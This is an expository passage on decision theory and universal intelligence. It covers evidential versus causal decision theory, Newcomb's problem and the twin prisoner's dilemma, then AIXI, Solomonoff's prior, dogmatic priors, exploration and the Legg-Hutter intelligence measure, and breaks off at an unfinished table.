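# Decision theory and universal theories of intelligence as foundations for artificial general intelligence

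## What do decision theory and theories of universal intelligence each contribute to the design of an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and what it wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it mostly with people in mind. Theories of universal intelligence come from computer science and are much newer. They are attempts to define mathematically an agent that would do well in any world a computer could simulate, or a score for how close a given agent comes to that ideal. The best known is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

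Both subjects bear on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could handle roughly the whole range of problems that people handle. Anyone who wants to build one, or to predict how one would behave, needs some account of what it means to choose well. Theorists of universal intelligence assume very little about the world and focus mostly on learning. Decision theorists usually take the agent's beliefs as given, and much of their literature concerns a small set of awkward cases in which the agent's choice is evidence about something it cannot affect.

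### Actions, percepts and rewards

In the common model of an agent, the agent acts, receives a percept from the environment (everything outside the agent), and then acts again. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the usual notation, in which a₁ is the first action, e₁ is the first percept, and the history, or record of everything so far, is the string a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. Similarly, an environment gives a probability for each percept, for every history and next action.

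For example, an agent might play a guessing game. On each turn it calls heads or tails, a coin is flipped, and the reward is 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one. The coin comes up heads seven times in ten, but the agent does not know this at the start. "Always call heads" is one policy. Another is "call whichever side has come up more often so far", which earns slightly less because of early mistakes but would also work with a coin biased towards tails.

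To compare policies one needs a single number. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an extension of Hutter's theory, use the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred turns away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Multiplying by (1 − γ) only rescales the sum, so that V lies between 0 and 1 whenever each reward does. Always calling heads has a value of 0.7. Since the environment may respond to the whole history, the same loop covers chess, a conversation, or a market where other traders are also learning.

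### Unknown worlds and short programs

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan, but one that doesn't also needs a list of possible environments and some estimate of how likely each one is. Theorists of universal intelligence use about the largest list they can work with, essentially every computable environment.

A function is computable if some program returns the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Squaring a number is computable, and so is listing the legal moves in a chess position. The standard example of a function that is not computable takes a program and its input, and returns 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program gets this right in every case. A computable environment can still be random. For example, a biased coin is computable because a program can calculate the probability of heads, even though no program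 can predict the result of each flip.

The weights on the list come from a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, and for that one needs a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object and then stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

U is the reference machine, in effect the choice of programming language. A string of a million binary digits that just repeats 01 has very low complexity, because one line of code prints it. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program computes them. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that quotes the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string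 in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that changing the reference machine shifts a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This is because one machine can run a translator for the other's programs, and the translator has a fixed length. A more serious problem is that K is uncomputable. If some program could compute it, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print it. That program would be a short description of a string that has no short description, which is a contradiction.

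Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the subject, used complexity to assign probabilities. Each hypothesis ν gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival begins with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The weights are then updated by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this prior also follows an older maxim, which they credit to Epicurus, of keeping every theory that fits the observations. AIXI is the agent that plans optimally with such a prior over environments.

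### How an act changes the odds

Decision theory uses utility in place of the loop's reward. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Discounted reward is one possible utility, so V is an expected utility.

An agent choosing between actions needs to consider how each action changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have had more fun by not studying, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chances of passing. Suppose she would pass with probability 0.9 if she studied and 0.2 if she did not, and the utilities are 1 for passing after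 studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, which is higher than the 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

The probability of a state of the world must therefore depend on the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over what kind of dependence counts:

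EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S)

Each sum runs over the possible states S, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. P(S | A) is the conditional probability of S given that the agent does A. A > S means "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". If A has no influence on S, the probability of A > S is just P(S). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this version of CDT to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later found versions that avoid such conditionals and give the same results in the cases below. The two formulas agree for the student because studying is both a sign and a cause of passing.

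### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which they disagree. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes that Nozick's own version had two opaque boxes and gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only the agent's "enormous confidence" in it.

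| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal money. Under EDT the agent uses the probability of each forecast given its own act:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

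Under CDT the forecast lies in the past and the act cannot influence it, so the same probability p that the opaque box is full goes into both sums:

- One box: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these payoffs an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

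One-boxers argue that money was the only goal, and that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that this comparison is unfair. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the analogy that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. Similarly, two-boxers say, the one-boxers had a full box in front of them and would have left with 1,001,000 had they taken both.

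In his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, named after the one-boxers' taunt, Lewis tried to strengthen that answer. A two-boxer himself, he hoped to show that a good enough predictor could make rational agents poor on anybody's account of rationality, but he found that he could not. Suppose the predictor promises to fill the box only for people who will choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. Once the agent believes the promise, the choice that brings the million has the higher expected utility under EDT, so it is not irrational by that standard, and the scenario is contradictory. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent cannot foresee at the moment of choice that acting rationally will leave it poor, although it can still have bad luck. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, but for an engineer who mainly cares how an agent fares, this asymmetry counts against CDT.

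The best argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem involves a friend who can see inside the opaque one. Whether that box is empty or full, the friend will want the agent to take both, because doing so adds a thousand. The agent knows this without being told, and it seems perverse to act against the advice that any well-informed well-wisher would give. An exercise in the same textbook chapter raises a related problem for EDT. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents unless the agent pays 100,000. An EDT agent that sees the contents will take both boxes, since only the extra thousand is then at stake. A 99% accurate predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so looking is worth about 11,000. Paying not to look and then taking only the opaque box is worth 890,000, so the agent pays to avoid free information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy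 cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

Nozick himself objected to EDT with a case about heredity, which he restated in 1974 in a letter printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Becoming an academic would be evidence that he carries the gene, so by conditional probabilities he should play baseball. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career does not change who the father was. EDT's defenders can fairly reply that the son already knows he would rather be a scholar, and once he has taken that evidence into account, his career decision adds little.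 In Newcomb's problem the forecast tracks the final choice, so the choice remains evidence about the forecast however well the agent knows its own leanings. The reply does depend on the agent knowing its own preferences that well.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 letters to the magazine from readers who tried to resolve the paradox favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the rest rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, by 39.0% to 31.2% in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

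### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Predictors of this kind are rare, but copies raise the same difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation in 1950, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of its payoffs: defecting against a cooperator is best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector is worst. These numbers fit, with the row player's payoff first:

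| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Defect | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now let the other player be a twin, a copy of the agent that makes the same choice with probability q. The copies cannot communicate. Under EDT:

- Cooperate: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1
- Defect: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q

Cooperation is better when 2q − 1 > 2 − 2q, that is, when q exceeds 3/4. With q = 0.9, the agent expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. With q = 0.7, it expects 0.4 and 0.6, so it defects. Under CDT, the agent treats the twin's choice as fixed and outside its influence. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p. Defecting is therefore always worth 1 more, even when the agent is certain that the twin will make the same choice.

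Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Each prisoner can take a small sure gain, and each receives a large gain if and only if the other declines the small one. Replacing "the other declines" with "a predictor forecasts that I decline" gives Newcomb's problem. The forecast can be made at any time, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Lewis also showed that EDT and CDT conflict when the average reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small gain to the large one. In Newcomb's problem r is 1/1,000, so the threshold is 0.5005. In the game above, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4, with reliability averaged over the two cases of cooperating and defecting. If a stranger's behaviour is unrelated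 to the agent's, this average is always exactly 1/2, however likely the stranger is to cooperate. An EDT agent therefore defects against such a stranger, as a CDT agent does.

The same arguments also apply to the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis held that it is rational to defect even against a perfect replica, because the agent's choice does not affect whether the replica cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue for cooperation, because an agent that recognises its copy can foresee that both will choose alike, and mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection. Neither copy's choice causes the other's, but their view seems more useful for agents that really are copies, because such an agent never gets the +2 for defecting while the other cooperates.

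### Beliefs, choices and copied software

A theory of universal intelligence gives an agent a prior over computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and a standard of success, expected reward. Decision theory covers how the agent's beliefs about its own action should affect its choice. This question hardly arises in the basic agent-environment loop, because the environment takes the action as an input, like a button press in a video game, and the agent needs no beliefs about what it will do.

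The choice of decision theory can matter when an agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and they give two ways for it to plan. Under EDT, it treats each action it considers as evidence about which world it is in. Under CDT, it updates its beliefs only on percepts and treats its actions as interventions from outside. The two rules can lead to different behaviour even with the same prior and reward, and neither Solomonoff's weights nor the definition of V determines which to use.

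This choice arises more often for software than for people, because a company can run thousands of copies of one program at once. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though its decision steered both. AI systems that aren't exact copies can still choose alike. Those built on the same base model share much of what shapes their choices, and separately built systems may arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks. Two copies of a program with the same input and the same random numbers have q = 1. Different inputs or separate random numbers can lower q, and one would have to measure whether it stays above 3/4.

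Programs are also easy to inspect and predict. Anyone who has the code can read it and run it in advance on the situation it will face. Lewis thought simulation was the best method of prediction, and he allowed that a replica might be a pattern of bits in a computer. Simulating a person this way was science fiction, but running a program in advance is an ordinary test before release. Friends, employers and opponents also predict people, less accurately, by reading their intentions from faces and habits. Lewis considered everyday prisoner's dilemmas to be Newcomb problems already, although another person is usually a rough replica at best.

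Another difference is who can act before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes a favourable prediction, but still irrational to take one box when the moment comes. People cannot easily give themselves dispositions on purpose, but a programmer can give an agent one by writing its program. If a predictor will later read that program, even a programmer who reasons by CDT has a causal reason to write one that takes one box. In two later proposals, functional and updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure or its whole policy.

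## How does AIXI define the best possible general agent?

AIXI's only difficulty is that it does not know which environment it is in. Its definition does not involve predictors or copies of the agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, μ, and can calculate which actions bring the most reward, given unlimited time. Hutter then replaces μ with a universal prior, ξ, the Greek letter "xi" that gives AIXI its name.

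### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff designed his prior for pure prediction, in which a learner watches a string of binary digits and forecasts the next one. Imagine writing a program for the reference machine U by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The prior probability of a string that starts with x is the chance that such a random program prints one:

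ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output starts with x

Up to a constant factor, this is the same as adding up the probabilities that the computable hypotheses give to x, with the weights 2^(−K(ν)) from before. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so in the weighted form

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

for every computable hypothesis ν and every string x. This property is known as dominance. However long the string gets, ξ never gives it less than a fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it.

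Dominance limits how often the predictor can go wrong. If a 1,000-bit program prints the whole sequence, the probability that ξ assigns to the digits so far can never fall below 2^(−1000). This probability is the product of the probabilities ξ assigned to each digit in turn, so it at least halves whenever ξ assigns the correct digit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

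Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences, assuming only that the true distribution μ is computable. He bounded the expected sum, over all time, of the squared difference between ξ's probability for the next digit and the true probability. In Hutter's version, the bound is about 0.35 · K(μ), plus a constant. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so ξ's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

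### A mixture of environments

A string of digits takes the same course whatever the predictor forecasts, but an agent's percepts depend on its actions. Each hypothesis therefore has to be an environment that takes actions as input. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the resulting mixture in current notation:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over all environments ν, and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν, for example 2^(−K(ν)). The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are simply given. After a history h, Bayes' rule changes the weights to

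w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities of the percepts in h, given the actions in h. An environment gains weight if it predicted the percepts better than the mixture as a whole did. In the guessing game described earlier, let the coin be either fair or biased 70% towards heads, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.6, so a single head raises the weight of the biased coin to 0.5 × 0.7/0.6, or about 0.58. An environment that gave zero probability to what actually happened drops out for good. The agent's own actions never shift the weights, because no environment in the mixture assigns them a probability.

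### The AIXI equation

To choose an action, the agent has to look ahead, and it does so by working backwards from the last turn of its life. On that turn it would take the action with the highest expected reward. This gives a value for every situation it could be in at that point, which it uses to find the best action on the turn before, and so on back to the present. The procedure alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions, and computer scientists call it expectimax. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With e for a percept, it is

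aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The symbols are easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program for an environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine that runs it.
- The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ selects the programs that would output exactly these percepts in response to these actions. Adding up 2^(−ℓ(q)) over them gives the prior probability of the percepts.
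- k is the current turn and m is the last one, so rₖ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come.
- Each Σ(e) adds up the possible percepts on one turn, and each max(a) takes the best action on that turn.
- The arg max at the front returns the best action itself, where max would return its value.

AIXI learns through the condition on q, which excludes from the sum any program that would have output something different from the percepts received up to turn k − 1. The equation does not divide by ξ(h) because that would scale the value of every action equally. Random environments need no separate treatment because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

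The choice of m, which determines how far ahead the agent looks, matters more. Hutter considers this horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. An agent rewarded at the end of each chess game would play terribly if it looked only one move ahead. Later work mostly replaces the fixed lifetime with discounted rewards over an unlimited future.

### A two-step example

Suppose the agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky one always gives a reward of 1 in a good world, which the agent assigns a probability of 0.4, and always gives 0 in a bad world. With one step left, the safe action has an expected reward of 0.5 and the risky one 0.4, so the agent chooses the safe action.

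With two steps left, the agent also considers what it would do next. If the risky action gives a reward of 1, the agent will know it is in the good world and will repeat the action. If the reward is 0, the agent will switch to the safe action. Playing safe first reveals nothing, so the agent would play safe again.

- Safe first: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- Risky first: 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1

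The agent therefore tries the risky action, although its immediate expected reward is lower. It does so because max and Σ alternate in the formula, which lets it choose its second action after seeing the result of the first. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would expect a total reward of 0.8 from two risky actions, 0.9 from one of each and 1.0 from two safe ones, so it would choose the safe action both times.

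With n steps left, by the same calculation, the risky action is worth trying whenever the probability of the good world is above 1/(n + 1). This threshold is 1/3 for two steps and 1/10 for nine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with learning algorithms that add a bonus for novelty. AIXI explores only when it expects to use what it finds, and it stops once it is sure enough.

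### What AIXI provably achieves

One theorem shows that in any computable environment, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept converge to the true ones along the history it actually follows. Its estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring also converges to the truth. The theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes. In the example, an agent that always plays safe predicts its reward of 0.5 perfectly but never learns how much reward the risky action would bring.

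AIXI also has the highest expected reward of any agent under its own prior, because it is defined as the policy that maximises that quantity. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that other agents can do better in particular environments. Maximising expected reward also gives AIXI the highest score on the Legg-Hutter measure, if the measure uses the same prior.

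A stronger guarantee would be that AIXI eventually does about as well in every environment as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter showed with a simple example that no agent can do this. There are two worlds and two possible first actions. In each world, one action leads to a reward of 1 on every turn from then on and the other leads to 0 forever, but the rewarded action differs between the two worlds. Whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, it will get 0 forever in one of them.

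Even without traps, acting can be far harder than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of N actions gives a reward, so in the worst case an agent fails N − 1 times before it finds the right one. If the right action takes 30 bits to specify, the agent can fail about a billion times. A Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 30 mistakes on a sequence that takes 30 bits to specify. Bounds on AIXI's errors that depend only on the complexity of the environment are therefore too weak to be very useful.

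Hutter proved that if some policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of a given class, then a Bayesian agent with a prior over that class does too. This covers classes such as slot-machine problems and repeated games, but not the class of all computable environments. In 2003 Hutter still expected AIXI to turn out universally optimal in a stronger sense. By 2010 he had conceded, in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, that the results were "not yet strong enough to allay all doubts". The main difficulty was finding a notion of optimality that was demanding but achievable.

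### Dogmatic priors

The problem arises even in the two-action example. If the agent lives forever with a discount factor of 0.99, it tries the risky action only when it gives the good world a probability above about 0.0099. An agent that starts at 0.005 takes the safe action, learns nothing from it, and so keeps taking it forever. If the world is good, the agent gets half the reward it could have had. According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false for some universal priors.

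Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad it can get. Pick any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first departure from it. Then build a new prior:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can favour one over the other, and the share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π means zero reward forever, so departing is worth less than 0.01 to it. It will keep following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this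 a dogmatic prior.

For example, suppose the task is to predict binary digits for a reward of 1 per correct answer, and π gets only every third digit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π can then earn only a third of the available reward, when guessing at random would earn half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

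The reference machine behind such a prior can be similar to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε = 0.01, the original machine's programs need only seven extra bits to run on it. A Solomonoff predictor would make only a few more mistakes as a result, but an agent can lose nearly all its potential reward. This is because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it forecasts, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

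There is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would exclude such a machine, although Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the choice of standard open. The problem can also arise when nobody has picked a machine to make trouble. The agent in the two-action example fails because of an ordinary low probability, and any prior over all environments has to give low probabilities to most of them.

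Leike and Hutter also undermined a result that Hutter had offered as support for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, but so is every other policy, including one that always does nothing. Any rival to a policy π must act differently from π at some point in some history. There is a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does what π does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI was both non-trivial and independent of the reference machine.

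### Exploration and its price

The usual repair is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that does the following:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the discounted future has passed. With a discount factor of 0.99, 99% of it has passed after 459 turns.
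3. Update the weights and draw again.

The agent that gave the good world a probability of 0.005 now draws that world about once in 200 attempts. When it does, it plays the risky action and learns the truth. Leike and colleagues proved that, in every environment in the agent's class, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, although the prior can delay this. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class.

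Thompson sampling gives up some expected reward. With one step left in the original example, the agent draws the good world with probability 0.4 and gambles, so its expected reward is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46, compared with 0.5 for AIXI.

Traps are a more serious problem. Suppose that in the bad world the risky action makes every later reward 0. AIXI never takes the risk, because a 0.4 chance of 1 per turn has a lower expected reward than a certain 0.5. A Thompson sampler will eventually sample the good world and take the risky action, and with probability 0.6 it will be trapped. It still satisfies the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, because inside the trap every policy gets 0. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because in the good world it keeps taking 0.5 per turn when it could get 1. Most people would probably prefer AIXI's behaviour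 here, which suggests that asymptotic optimality is not quite the right standard.

Leike and colleagues' second theorem concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that knew the environment. Under some conditions on discounting, regret per turn goes to zero if the environment is recoverable, meaning roughly that the agent can always undo its mistakes. An earlier fix, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. It has a similar drawback, as Leike and Hutter point out, because it must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

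### How far AIXI is from computable

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever reference machine AIXI uses. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If such a program existed, an environment could run it to predict AIXI's next action. The environment would give a reward of 0 as long as AIXI did what the program predicted, and 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight w, which would never shrink because the environment would correctly predict every reward. After enough rewards of 0, AIXI would expect a reward of less than w from continuing to act as predicted, but at least w from deviating. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

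Some uncomputable quantities are still limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value, even though nobody can tell at any given moment how close the guess is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this as the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Anything beyond it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter found that the original definition with an unlimited horizon is not, at least for some reference machines, and they identified two obstacles.

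Ties are one obstacle to computing AIXI's best action. If two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates for both keep changing, and no finite amount of calculation can establish that they will end up equal. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

The other obstacle is that some programs stop producing percepts. No algorithm can remove all of them from the list, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Hutter's original formula for an unlimited future counts reward only in histories that never end. An agent using it would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity without reward over a reward of 1 after which the world stops. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward when the agent receives it, so the agent chooses the 1. This also makes values easier to compute.

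In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine two readings of the missing probability. On the first, it is the agent's chance of dying. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 every turn, and another gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of killing the agent before it gets the reward. With each turn counting half as much as the one before, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. On the second reading, the missing probability is ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death. The choice of reading matters most for agents with goals other than reward, because on the first reading someone has to decide how good or bad each possible early ending is.

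With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best value. Solomonoff's predictions of the next digit are also limit computable, so near-optimal planning is no harder than prediction in this sense. A program could keep revising its choice of action until it settled on a good one, but nobody would know when it had settled. Practical approximations have to give up some of AIXI's generality. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it is also not among the computable environments it considers, so it cannot model a world that contains another AIXI.

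## Can intelligence be measured as average performance over all computable environments?

AIXI is a single ideal agent, and its definition does not measure how good any other agent is. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a score that does. They began with existing definitions of intelligence, and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One psychologist called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems.

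In most of the definitions, intelligence was a property of an individual dealing with an environment, involved succeeding at some goal, and depended on how well the individual could adapt to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

The definition does not refer to memory, reasoning or language. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that could not plan or learn would fail in many environments, so the definition covers these abilities implicitly. It also covers any useful abilities that humans lack.

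### From the definition to a formula

The formal version, now known as the Legg-Hutter measure, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. V represents the ability to achieve goals, and the sum represents the wide range of environments. The formula has no separate term for goals because the rewards in each environment define the goal. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) are the same as in AIXI's prior.

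The total reward has to be bounded. If an environment gave a reward of 1 on every turn forever, V would be infinite, and so would the score, however small that environment's weight. Discounting would solve this, but then the score would depend on the discount factor. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails by 900 to 936. Which agent is better therefore depends on the time horizon, and a discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of only about 20 turns.

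Legg and Hutter wanted one definition with no such setting to choose, so they admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how quickly its own rewards shrink. V lies between 0 and 1, and so does Υ, because the weights add up to at most 1.

One of their examples is a playground slide. On turn k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and receives 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever, while one that considers the next two will climb and earn more than five times as much over each pair of turns.

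Legg and Hutter use small environments like this one to argue that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lowest of these. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, and it scores higher still if it remembers more of the history or plans further ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below the agent with the table because it can only play chess, which is just one environment with a small weight.

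AIXI has the highest score by construction. Υ is the weighted average of an agent's expected rewards in each environment, which equals its expected reward under a mixture of those environments, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this quantity. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure is good. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

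### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A earns 1 in the first and nothing in the others, and agent B earns 1 in the second and third and nothing in the first.

| Environment | Who earns 1 | Complexity on machine U | Weight | Complexity on machine U′ | Weight |
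|---|---|---|---|---|---|
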